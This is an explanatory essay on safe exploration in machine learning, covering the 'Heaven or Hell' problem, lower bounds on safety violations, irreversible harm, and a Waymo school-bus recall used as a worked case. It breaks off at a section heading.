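# Can an AI system learn where danger lies without ever causing harm?

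## Violations, harm and what a learner can know

Safe exploration is the part of machine learning that deals with systems that learn by trial and error and can do damage while they learn. A mistake in a video game loses a few points, but a mistake by a surgical robot or a driverless car can do serious harm. Researchers therefore ask whether such a system can find out where the dangers lie without running into them. Some of their answers are proofs about idealised learners, and others come from engineering practice and from the reports that companies file after something has gone wrong.

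### Heaven or Hell

In the simplest and hardest version of the problem, a learner must choose between two actions, A and B. One leads to high reward at every later step, and the other leads to no reward at every later step, with no way out. Nothing indicates which action is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

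No learner, however much computing power it has, can guarantee a chance of ending in Hell below one half. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, action A leads to Heaven and B to Hell, and in the second they are swapped. Before its first move the learner has seen the same things in both worlds, so it must choose A with the same probability, p, in both. It then ends in Hell with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and at least one of these is a half or more. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly a half in each, so no learner can guarantee better than the coin. The first move reveals everything about the two actions, but the learner can no longer use that knowledge.

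Marcus Hutter used the same construction in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, to show that no single system, not even the idealised agent the paper studies, does well in both worlds.

Real actions always come with some clue about their danger, which is why the practical problem is not hopeless. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer, but that knowledge comes from somewhere other than trying the two options. The puzzle removes all such knowledge to isolate what a learner cannot find out from its own trials.

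### Learning by acting

A *learner* is anything that changes its behaviour in response to experience. The *environment* is everything the learner acts on and receives observations from, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Exploration* means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn from the result. Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration methods do not take danger into account. One method picks an action at random some of the time, and another treats anything the learner has not yet tried as if it were excellent.

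*Feedback* is what the learner gets back after it acts, usually a number that researchers call a reward. The learner typically sees only the result of the action it took, not the results other actions would have had. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the real world one sees whether a catastrophe happened but never how likely it was. If a car runs a red light and meets nobody, for example, the feedback is misleading because it doesn't reflect the risk.

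*Regret* is how much worse the learner did while learning than some reference policy would have done. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) gives a small example. One action is known to give a reward of 1 each round. A second gives either 2 every round or −2 every round, and the learner does not know which. The learner should try the second action once. If the reward is 2, it keeps choosing that action and its regret is zero. If the reward is −2, it has received 3 less than the known action would have given. It then returns to the known action and incurs no further regret. No algorithm can improve on that worst case of 3, however long the game runs.

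In Heaven or Hell, over a thousand steps, a learner that takes the wrong turn at the first step has a regret of 999, because a reference policy that went to Heaven collects a reward of 1 at every later step. This learner and the learner in the earlier example each tried an unknown action once, but only the earlier one could go back.

Plaut and colleagues note that some earlier work compares the learner's performance only with what was still possible from the state it had already reached. By that measure a learner in Hell scores perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. A proof of low regret therefore gives no assurance against ruin until one has checked which comparison it uses.

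Most of this theory describes the environment as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the learner picks an action, and that action and the environment's current state determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, regardless of what happened earlier. Heaven and Hell are states that the learner can never leave.

### Violation, exposure, incident, harm, catastrophe

In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo driverless cars drove past stopped school buses in the United States. Waymo traced the cause to a software release dated 20 August, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The release had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with its red lights flashing then classed themselves as being in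 the way and drove on to clear the road.

Each of those passes was a *violation*, an act that breaks a safety constraint whether or not it hurts anyone. *Exposure* is the number of times a learner takes an unsafe action, including the times when nothing goes wrong. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) defines the term formally. An action is unsafe if its probability of causing damage exceeds a set limit, and each use of it adds one to the exposure. If an action does damage one time in a hundred, a learner that keeps using it will take a hundred tries, on average, to cause damage for the first time.

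An *incident* is a violation or a harm that somebody observes and counts, so the number of incidents depends on who is looking. In the first event that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then went on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring found the event, and no citation followed. Waymo later knew of 12 citations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. NHTSA had opened its first investigation in October 2025 because of media reports, according to the summary sheet for its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). None of these figures measures exposure, the number of times any car in the fleet passed a stopped bus.

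*Harm* is actual injury or damage. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, although in one of the Austin cases the car started moving while a student was crossing the street. Harm can also occur without a violation, since a car that follows every rule may still hit someone who runs into the road.

A hypothetical medical case makes the differences between these terms clearer. Suppose a hospital program adjusts doses of a blood thinner and must never exceed a set limit for patients with weak kidneys. It exceeds the limit once for each of forty patients. Three of them bleed, of whom two recover and one dies, and the other thirty-seven are unharmed. The staff report two of the bleeds and attribute the third to the patient's illness. That makes forty violations, an exposure of forty, three harms and two incidents. If someone audits the dosing log a year later, the number of incidents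 rises to forty, although nothing new has happened to any patient.

The death is a *catastrophe*, meaning a harm of any scale that nobody can undo or make up for later. Plaut and colleagues apply the word to serious medical errors, robotic vehicle crashes and attacks on infrastructure.

Official definitions of "incident" vary. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". Under these definitions, a car passing a school bus without touching anyone would probably count as a hazard. Incident totals for the same fleet can therefore differ widely between reporting systems.

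### The learner is usually a fleet and its developer

In the theory, the learner adjusts after every act, but the developers of most deployed products collect experience, change the software and release a new version. The Waymo car that passed a bus on 22 September learned nothing from it and would have done the same the next morning. It was the fleet, together with the people who maintain it, that changed in response to experience. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events identified the behaviour and wrote a fix. On 30 October a company committee decided to release it outside the normal schedule, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed it in steps on all 3,067 vehicles.

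A single try in the theorems corresponds most closely here to a software release, which thousands of cars then run on every street they use, so one try can involve a great deal of exposure. Forty-four days passed between the first known event and the start of the fix, and the last citation dates from 14 November, when the rollout was nearly over. The danger came with the August release, an ordinary update meant as an improvement, and nobody had set out to explore anything.

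An update also doesn't prove that the system has learned. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school-bus violations had happened after the company said the fix was fully in place.

### Three readings of the question

"Without ever causing harm" can mean at least three things, and the answer is not the same for all of them.

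"Without ever causing harm" may mean that *this system* never causes harm. This is often possible if somebody else supplies the knowledge. A self-driving car that starts out with a working rule against passing stopped school buses does not have to pass one to learn that doing so is wrong.

"Without ever causing harm" may mean that nobody causes harm at any point in the system's development, which is a much harder standard to meet. Harm caused by earlier versions and test vehicles then counts, and perhaps so do the accidents that supplied the data. Someone can learn about tigers safely from a book, but the book probably draws on the experience of people who were attacked. How far back to go is partly a matter of how we choose to count. It seems reasonable to hold a developer responsible for harm caused by its own test fleet and previous releases, but not for the whole history of road accidents.

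Or it may mean that harm is *very unlikely*, which is the form that many mathematical guarantees take. Two details of these guarantees matter, and the first is what the probability applies to. Castellano and colleagues prove that their method finds every unsafe action with probability one. This guarantee covers what the learner eventually knows, not whether it avoids harm while learning. They say that unsafe events during training are unavoidable because the learner starts without a model of its environment.

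The other detail is whether the probability is per act or over a lifetime. A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through ten thousand steps without one. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the step-by-step chances together, and require the total risk of catastrophe beyond the reference adviser's own to shrink towards zero, rather than accepting a low average risk per step.

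In Heaven or Hell, a learner with no outside information fails on all three readings. If someone gives it a reliable tip about which action is which, it succeeds on the first and third. Whether it succeeds on the second depends on how that person learned which action is which. A developer could therefore honestly answer yes on the first reading and no on the second for the same product.

### Try it, give it up, or find out

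A learner that does not know whether an action is dangerous can try it. This is sensible when a mistake carries a penalty of only 3, but reckless when a mistake is permanent. Trying also means accepting some violations, and theory can set a lower bound on how many.

A learner can give up a potentially harmful action if it has something harmless to do instead. Heaven or Hell, as stated, has no harmless option. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) adds one by letting the learner abstain at any step for a guaranteed reward of zero. But abstaining teaches the learner nothing about what the action would have done, so a learner that always abstains is safe but never finds out which actions are dangerous.

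Companies and officials use this option too. Waymo's cars had a second fault, in which a car on a faster road might slow down for standing water and then drive into it. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could operate and updated their maps while the permanent remedy was still in development, and that every affected vehicle had the interim change by 20 April 2026. In the school-bus case, the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. An NHTSA official then asked the company whether it had done so and whether it had a suitable software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

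The remaining option is to get information from outside the trial. An older puzzle with nearly the same name, which Bonet published in 1998, shows how much difference this can make. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learner in a T-shaped maze with heaven at one end of the crossbar and hell at the other, and the two may swap places between attempts. A priest at the foot of the T knows which is which. The best policy is to walk away from the goal first, consult the priest, and then go to heaven. *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (2023) uses a version in which each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and hell a penalty of 1, so the detour adds only a small penalty compared with the one it helps the learner avoid.

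The puzzle is easier because the walk to the priest is safe and the priest is always right. The second paper also uses a harder problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the learner can listen before opening either. The learner may need to listen several times before it can trust what it hears. Human advisers (whom the theory calls mentors), simulators and records of past accidents are mostly more like listening at the door than asking the priest. They can be wrong, so the learner has to decide how much evidence is enough.

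## Why a learner with no outside information must cause some violations

A learner with no adviser, manual or simulator can learn only from the results of its own actions. In Heaven or Hell, it could do no better than a coin toss because the first mistake was permanent. If it can survive its mistakes and try again, it can do much better, and can eventually find every dangerous action available to it. But it has to do some damage along the way, and one can prove how much.

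### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a learner has a fixed list of actions and can use any of them as often as it likes. Each action has some chance, μ, of doing damage every time the learner uses it. This chance is zero for safe actions and positive for unsafe ones. After each use the learner sees whether damage occurred, and it gets no other information. Its task is to drop every unsafe action and keep every safe one.

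A learner that is certain to discard every unsafe action and keep every safe one must cause at least one damaging event for each unsafe action. Suppose it could drop an unsafe action A after fifty uses without damage. In a second world that is identical except that A is safe, fifty clean uses are also possible, and in fact more likely. The learner would have the same evidence there, so it would drop A and lose a safe action. The same argument applies after five thousand clean uses, or none. A learner that never discards a safe action can therefore drop A only after A has done damage.

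Allowing the learner an occasional error hardly helps. Suppose we accept a 5% chance that it discards any given safe action. A record with no damage is at least as likely when action A is safe as when it is unsafe, so the learner can discard an unsafe A before it causes damage at most 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, A must cause damage before the learner can discard it. In general, allowing an error rate of δ lowers the minimum expected number of damaging events per unsafe action from 1 to 1 − δ.

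A learner can expect to cause less damage if it needs to find only one workable action. It can pick an action at random, repeat it until it does damage, and then switch to another. With ten actions of which three are unsafe, this learner has a 70% chance of never doing any damage, and it causes three-eighths of a damaging event on average, rather than the three needed to identify every unsafe action. However, it learns almost nothing about the other actions, some of which may be far more useful. It also can't be certain that its chosen action is safe, because an action with a 1% chance of damage per use has about a 5% chance of causing none in 300 uses.

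### Dropping an action at its first damage

Castellano and colleagues analyse a simple learner that causes exactly one damaging event per unsafe action, the minimum possible. They call it the Flawless Inspector because it accepts no chance of damage. It starts with a list of all actions and tries one from the list in each round. If the action does damage, the learner removes it permanently. Otherwise, the list stays the same.

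The learner removes an action from the list the first time it does damage, so it never removes a safe action. If it keeps trying every remaining action, the number of damaging events eventually equals the number of unsafe actions. The exposure, which counts every use of an unsafe action, is larger because most of those uses do no damage. An unsafe action that does damage with probability μ takes 1/μ uses, on average, to do so for the first time, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over all unsafe actions.

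Suppose a learner has ten actions, three of them unsafe, with chances of damage of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 per use. On average, it takes 2 uses of the first to cause damage, 10 of the second and 100 of the third. The learner can therefore expect up to 112 violations, exactly three of which do damage. The least dangerous action accounts for 100 of the 112 because the learner takes longest to discover that it is unsafe.

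Individual runs can differ widely from these averages. The third action has a 37% chance of still being on the list after 100 uses, and about a 5% chance after 300. If the learner picks evenly from its list, it needs about 820 rounds on average to remove all three. Even then it cannot tell that it has finished, because nobody told it how many unsafe actions there were.

Still, the total number of violations is finite, however long the learner runs. Castellano and colleagues contrast this with the standard version of the problem, where the learner looks for the action with the highest average reward and its regret grows without limit. One damaging event is enough to show that an action can do damage, whereas telling the best action from a close second takes ever finer comparisons.

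The same arithmetic applies to rules that a learner can break without anyone noticing. If people notice and report one violation in fifty to the developer, then 1/50 replaces μ, and the learner will commit fifty violations on average by the time the developer first hears of one.

### When some damage is allowed

A standard of zero damage would rule out driving, since every way of driving a car carries some risk of a crash. In practice, an action usually counts as unsafe only if its damage rate exceeds some limit. This makes the learner's job much harder. Acceptable actions sometimes cause damage too, so one damaging event no longer shows that an action is unsafe, and the learner has to estimate the action's damage rate.

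Castellano and colleagues use Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. The learner keeps a score for each action, which measures how much better the action's record fits an unacceptable damage rate than an acceptable one. The score rises each time the action causes damage and falls each time it doesn't. The learner drops the action when its score reaches a threshold, which depends on how often the learner is allowed to wrongly drop an acceptable action.

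Suppose the limit on the rate of damaging events is 1%, a rate of 0.5% or less is clearly acceptable, and the learner may wrongly drop an acceptable action 5% of the time. Each damaging event then adds log(0.01/0.005), or about 0.693, to the action's score. Each clean use subtracts log(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005, so it takes about 138 clean uses to cancel one damaging event. The learner drops the action when its score reaches log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. An action with a true rate of 1% has 99 clean uses for every damaging one, so its score rises by about 0.19 per damaging event on average. It therefore takes about 15 damaging events, over about 1,540 uses, for the learner to drop it.

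The Flawless Inspector would have dropped the same action after 100 uses and a single damaging event. Tolerating a 0.5% damage rate therefore makes an action with a 1% rate take about fifteen times longer to detect, and the delay grows quickly as the tolerated rate approaches the action's actual rate. The table applies the same formula to other tolerated rates. The true averages for the last three rows are somewhat higher than shown, because the score rises in jumps and overshoots the threshold.

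| Damage rate treated as acceptable | Average uses before the learner drops a 1% action | Damaging events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (drop at first damage) | 100 | 1 |
| 0.2% | about 370 | about 4 |
| 0.5% | about 1,540 | about 15 |
| 0.8% | about 12,800 | about 128 |

A much more dangerous action stands out sooner. With the 0.5% standard, an action that does damage one time in ten reaches a score of 3.0 after about 50 uses. It must still do damage at least five times to get there, because four times cannot raise the score that high.

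The learner can speed up the test in two ways. It can widen the gap between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, but then the test guarantees nothing about actions in between, some of which may stay on the list forever. Or it can lower the line, but then it rejects more acceptable actions. Castellano and colleagues simulated this second trade-off with 1,000 actions, whose damage rates ranged from 0 to 20%, and a limit of 10%. When they allowed more wrongful rejections, exposure fell, but the learner kept fewer safe actions.

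### Danger that shows up several steps later

The discussion so far has covered only actions that cause damage immediately. In many tasks, an earlier action that looked harmless at the time makes the damage unavoidable. A car that enters an icy bend too fast has not yet hit anything, but the driver may no longer be able to keep it on the road.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, define a set of *potentially unsafe* states. The set starts with every state that breaks the constraint. It then adds any state in which every available action has some chance of leading to a state already in the set, and this is repeated for each earlier step. An action is safe only if none of its possible results is in the set.

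Castellano and colleagues' algorithm for this setting does the same marking from experience. When an action does damage, the learner marks it. Once every action in a state is marked, the learner also marks any action it has seen lead to that state. The expected exposure is again finite, and its bound grows with the number of state-action pairs, the longest delay before damage can appear, and the rarity of the rarest transition.

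This guarantee assumes that the learner can try any action from any state, but a real car can't start a trial in the middle of a skid. Castellano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to avoid the walls of a five-by-five square and one obstacle in the middle. To map the dangers across 28,224 combinations of position, heading and action, they ran two million episodes, each of which started at random and ended with a collision or after 100 steps. Nobody would let a physical robot collect the map this way. A second learner that started with this map reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary learner did so in 49 out of 100 after 50,000 training episodes.

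### Violations that keep growing, and violations that stop

Xiong and colleagues measure violations by how far they exceed the limit. If the limit is 0.5 and the learner enters a state with a cost of 0.6, the violation adds 0.1 to the total. A state under the limit adds nothing, so safe steps can't offset unsafe ones, although they can in methods that control only the average. The learner sees a noisy reading of a state's cost whenever it enters that state.

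Their algorithm treats each state as safe until the evidence against it is strong. It also records which states have followed which actions, and uses this record to work out which states are potentially unsafe. They prove that the total violation is of order √(ST) + S²AH², up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and T the total number of steps.

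The first term comes from noise. After n visits to a state, the learner's estimate of its cost is accurate to within about 1/√n, so a state that still looks safe can exceed the limit by only about that much. Adding this up over all visits to all states gives √(ST). The second term comes from new transitions. When an action leads to a state it has never led to before, the plan for that episode may fail, and the rest of the episode may be unsafe. This can happen at most S²AH times, and each time can make up to H steps unsafe.

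With 100 states, the first term grows from about 1,000 after ten thousand steps to about 10,000 after a million, so the average violation per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. With five actions and episodes of twenty steps, the second term is 20 million, which is more than the learner could accumulate in a million steps even if it broke the constraint as badly as possible at every step. The formula therefore shows how violations grow over very long runs but is little help in predicting what will happen in a short one.

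Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the √(ST) growth in every environment if it must also perform well. The proof again uses worlds that look alike. In the first world, one state is safe but gives no reward, and many others give high reward but exceed the limit by a tiny amount. In its twin, one of the high-reward states is just within the limit. To collect a good reward in the twin, a learner must spend much of its time in high-reward states. If the excess is about √(S/T), then T steps are too few to tell the two worlds apart, so the learner also spends much of its time in high-reward states in the first world, where they all exceed the limit. Over T steps, an excess of √(S/T) per step adds up to √(ST). The result covers only learners whose regret is small in every environment, at most 1/24 of the largest possible total reward. A learner that didn't need to collect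 any reward could stay in the safe state, if it knew which one that was.

The bound improves if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed gap. It becomes S/gap + S²AH², which no longer grows with time, apart from a logarithmic factor. The learner needs on the order of 1/gap² visits to recognise an unsafe state, and if each visit exceeds the limit by the gap, that state contributes about 1/gap to the total. This total measures the size of the violations, not their number. A state that exceeds the limit by 0.01 takes a hundred times as many visits to identify as one that exceeds it by 0.1, so a regulator who counts incidents without regard to severity could see the highest counts from the least unsafe states.

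Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, calculate how hard it is to identify the dangers in a particular environment. For an action that itself exceeds the limit, the difficulty is 1/gap², where the gap is the amount by which the action exceeds the limit. For an action that is dangerous only because it may lead to a dangerous state, the difficulty is that of recognising the state as dangerous, divided by the chance of reaching it.

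Suppose an action causes no immediate harm, but one time in a hundred it leads to a state with two possible actions, both of which exceed the limit by 0.1. The learner has to rule out both, because if either were acceptable there would be a safe way out. Each has a difficulty of 100, so the state has a difficulty of 200. Dividing by the 0.01 chance of reaching that state gives 20,000 for the original action. Zuo and colleagues prove, for a simple family of branching problems, that the expected number of uses is at least the difficulty times log(1/2δ)/32, where δ is the allowed chance of error. At 5% error, the learner must use the original action at least about 1,440 times on average before ruling it out. For an action that itself exceeds the limit by 0.1, the minimum is only about seven.

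Zuo and colleagues also warn that low variation in the data is not evidence of safety, because an unsafe action can produce the same low cost every time until a rare bad outcome occurs. Their algorithm uses variation to learn about rewards faster, but not to assess costs.

### Dangers that never come up

All these learners try to find every danger, or at least every danger within reach of a safe policy. A system with one fixed job may need to learn much less. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider a controller that already has a policy for its task and is also subject to a safety constraint. If the constraint forbids the action the policy selects, the controller takes the nearest allowed action.

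Suppose a car's policy is to take a certain bend at 40 mph, but the fastest safe speed is 30. If a constraint limits the car to certain speeds, and the car chooses the allowed speed closest to 40, the constraint must allow 30 and forbid everything above 30 and up to 50, because those speeds are unsafe and at least as close to 40 as 30 is. It need not forbid 80, because the car will never choose 80 when it could choose 30. Massiani and colleagues call the unsafe actions that must be forbidden the *critical set*. They prove that a constraint which allows the best safe action gives the right behaviour exactly when it excludes the whole critical set, even if it is wrong about every other action.

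In their simulation, a simple hovering craft with a fixed policy learned its constraint from 196 steps over twenty episodes. It failed four times, the last in the fifteenth episode, even though it started with some prior knowledge in the form of a cautious estimate of where it was safe. Its learned estimate of the safe region was 43% too small, yet its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the control range on average. When the researchers replaced the fixed policy with one that chose randomly, every unsafe action became critical and the learner had to map almost the entire safe region.

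The saving lasts only until the policy changes because, as Massiani and colleagues point out, the critical set changes with it. A developer who updates a system to do its job better may therefore expose it to dangers that its earlier policies did not lead it toward. The Waymo school-bus fault may be an example, since the August release introduced a new reason for some cars to drive on.

### Do real problems escape the floor?

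One might object that these lower bounds apply to artificial worlds in which nothing resembles anything else, whereas real dangers fall into types and usually give some warning.

The objection is valid for the √(ST) result, because the proof chooses the environment to suit the length of the run. The longer the run, the less the unsafe states exceed the limit. In any one environment that gap is fixed, and the violations eventually level off. But the floor of one damaging event per unsafe action doesn't rely on a worst case. It holds for every list of actions, provided that the only evidence about an action is the damage it does. The requirement that Zuo and colleagues derive doesn't rely on a worst case either, since it depends on the gaps and probabilities of the particular problem.

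So real structure helps by supplying other evidence. Suppose the three unsafe actions in the earlier example are all ways of passing a stopped school bus. A learner that treats them as one kind of action can drop all three as soon as any of them causes damage, most likely after a handful of violations instead of 112. Or suppose an unsafe action causes a visible near miss 20 times as often as it causes damage. A learner that drops actions at the first near miss will suffer damage from only about one unsafe action in 21.

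In both cases the learner must already know either that the actions belong together or that a near miss is a sign of danger. If it has grouped the actions wrongly, it will rule out safe ones, and it can't check the grouping without trying the actions. Liaw and Plaut sort research on safe exploration by the assumption each method uses to get round this problem, such as full knowledge of the constraint in advance or a fallback action known to be safe. The minimum number of violations is therefore best understood as the result of having no such assumption.

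In real conditions, the number of violations can also exceed the minimum. Dangers that remain after ordinary testing are likely to be those that rarely do damage, and these cause the most violations before they are discovered. A fault that does damage once in a million uses will cause, on average, a million violations before the first damage reveals it.

The Flawless Inspector drops an action the moment it does damage, which a fleet also can't do. If 3,000 cars each take some unsafe action once a day, with a one in a thousand chance of damage each time, they will cause about three damaging events a day. If the developer needs thirty days to find the fault and install a fix, the fleet will cause about ninety damaging events, compared with a theoretical minimum of one.

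## Harm that cannot be undone, and how far caution alone goes

The counts of violations so far assume that the learner still works after each damaging event and can learn from it. Most learning theory assumes something similar. As Liaw and Plaut explain, some work limits how much damage any single action can do. Other work restarts the learner from a fresh position after each episode, as happened two million times to the simulated robot that kept hitting walls. A third approach requires that the learner can get from any state to any other, a property called *ergodicity*.

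Under any of these assumptions, trying something once causes a limited loss, which becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough run. A one-off regret of 3 averages 0.003 per round over a thousand rounds and 0.000003 over a million. In Heaven or Hell, a wrong first move loses almost 1 per round however long the run lasts, because the total loss grows with the run. A learner that can recover from anything can therefore ignore danger and try every behaviour. Plaut and colleagues note that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially do this.

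The assumption that the world has no traps matters more than most simplifications. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare it with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms that assume a bell curve often do only slightly worse when real noise has another shape, but an algorithm that assumes there are no traps may enter one.

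### Why a learner that must find the best policy tries everything

Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines a less demanding goal that ignores past mistakes. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a given class, its performance approaches the best still possible from its current position. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this holds on average over time, so it can keep exploring forever at a falling rate. Neither version rules out irreversible harm, because an agent stuck in a trap meets the standard immediately, as with the lenient measure of regret described earlier.

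Cohen and colleagues prove that pursuing even this modest goal leads to ruin, given two premises. The first is that the agent's guarantee covers every *computable* environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These include worlds that never restart and worlds whose rules change on a certain date.

The second premise, "No Heaven", is that in the agent's actual world, where rewards range from 0 to 1, no course of action leads to rewards that stay close to 1 from some point onwards. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 from time to time, even infinitely often.

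It follows that any event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed course of action would bring the event about with at least some minimum probability. Once the event is inaccessible, the agent never has such an opportunity again.

The proof uses two worlds with the same record, like the arguments in the previous section. In the first world, a robot can cross a frozen lake, with a one in a thousand chance of falling through the ice each time. It crosses twenty times, gains nothing, and never crosses again. The second world is identical except that the twenty-first crossing brings maximal reward forever. A program could simulate this second world, so the robot's guarantee must cover it. But the robot has seen the same things in both worlds, so it never makes the twenty-first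 crossing in the second world either. It therefore collects distinctly less than the maximal reward forever, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument works for any number of crossings, so the robot must keep crossing forever. Its chance of surviving ten thousand crossings is about 0.005%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The "No Heaven" premise is needed because a robot that already collected almost the maximum reward would have nothing to gain from the twin's reward and could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time explores this much, so their conclusion applies to those agents even without the premise.

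If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated" because almost anything that can act in the real world has some means of destroying itself, and their example is a pen in a mental hospital. The word would not suit a chess program, which never had such means. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since opportunities for destruction may continue, but the share of the agent's time in which they occur must shrink toward zero.

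The theorem also covers harm to other people, because the event can be anything. If the event is "the agent kills a bystander", then either it happens or the opportunities end, perhaps because the agent has been destroyed first. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes, so an agent might run for centuries before either outcome.

Cohen and colleagues also tested three asymptotically optimal agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The three agents explored until they fell into traps, but a fourth agent, which left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were, avoided them.

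### Is the standard too strong?

One objection is that nobody needs a machine that does well in every conceivable world. In an online discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader pointed out that the guarantee covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Someone who knows that they won't change can skip most of the exploring. A co-author answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The paper gives an example from the childhood of one author, who thought he might be able to fly if he leapt from high enough up. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he did not try it.

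Other researchers had already questioned the standard. Leike and Hutter observed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap. Aslanides recommended taking the standard "with a grain of salt" in *AIXIjs* (2017) for the same reason. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats an agent's failure to meet the standard as a problem that better exploration can alleviate.

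The main alternative is a *Bayes-optimal* agent, which starts with a probability for each possible world (its *prior*) and chooses whatever has the highest expected reward. Such an agent may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 at every step after it, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent gives each step's reward 90% of the weight of the previous step's. At the start, a single test of the second action raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the test is worthwhile. If the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another test would then lower the expected value to at most 0.455, so the agent stops testing for good, even if the second action would start paying after step 200.

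Cohen and colleagues describe this behaviour as sensible, but how sensible it is depends on the agent's prior. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that such an agent can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. For example, an agent that starts out almost certain that the ice on a lake is solid will walk onto it, and one that starts out expecting every step to be dangerous may never move.

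So the reply is right that the theorem does not doom every learner, only those that must eventually find the best policy in any world they might be in. A learner without that requirement can survive, but whether it stops exploring at the right moment depends on its initial beliefs.

### Acting or abstaining when losses have no limit

Liaw and Plaut ask what a learner can achieve by caution alone when it has a harmless alternative to acting. Their model could describe a delivery drone whose software was tested in ordinary weather. Each day the learner sees the conditions as n numbers, scaled so that zero means the conditions it knows best. It then either commits, by flying its usual route, or abstains, by staying on the ground for a reward of zero. A flight can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit.

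The learner can assume that flying is worthwhile in the most familiar conditions and that similar conditions lead to similar results. The second assumption means that the reward for flying changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two sets of conditions. Distance from zero therefore measures both how unfamiliar a day is and how badly a flight could go.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that a single careless act can lead to infinite expected regret. Suppose a flight at distance d from familiar conditions has a payoff of 1 − Ld, and the learner always flies on the first day. Its regret that day is at least Ld − 1. If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret, and nothing the learner does later can reduce it.

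The average distance can be infinite even though the distance on every day is finite. Suppose the distance is between 1 and 2 on half of all days, between 2 and 4 on a quarter, between 4 and 8 on an eighth, and so on. Each band adds at least a half to the average, and there are infinitely many bands. This is a problem for standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once. It does not help to wait a fixed number of days before the first flight, or to fly on the first day with only some fixed probability.

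The infinity should not be taken too literally, because real losses have a ceiling. Suppose L is 1 and the distance exceeds d with probability 1/d, which fits the bands above. If the distance can never be more than a million, the expected regret of the first flight is about 14. Much of that average comes from rare days with enormous losses. An average of 14 might be acceptable to someone who can absorb a loss of a million, but not to someone whom that loss would ruin.

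The second result is that caution sometimes achieves nothing. Suppose a run lasts T days, each at distance T from familiar conditions, and every flight earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − LT in the other. The learner observes the same thing in both worlds until it flies, so the probability q that it ever flies is also the same. Flying even once loses at least LT − 1 in the bad world, and never flying loses T in the good one. Averaged over the two worlds, the learner's regret is therefore at least q(LT − 1)/2 + (1 − q)T/2.

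With T at 1,000 and L at 1, that comes to at least 499.5 whatever q is, so in at least one of the worlds the learner loses about half of what it could have earned. The loss grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee *sublinear* regret, whose daily average shrinks towards zero. (Liaw and Plaut's printed last step multiplies by the smaller of q and 1 − q, which can be zero, but the weighted average avoids that problem.) The learner can survive Heaven or Hell here by abstaining, but abstaining gives it no information about which world it is in.

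### The trusted region

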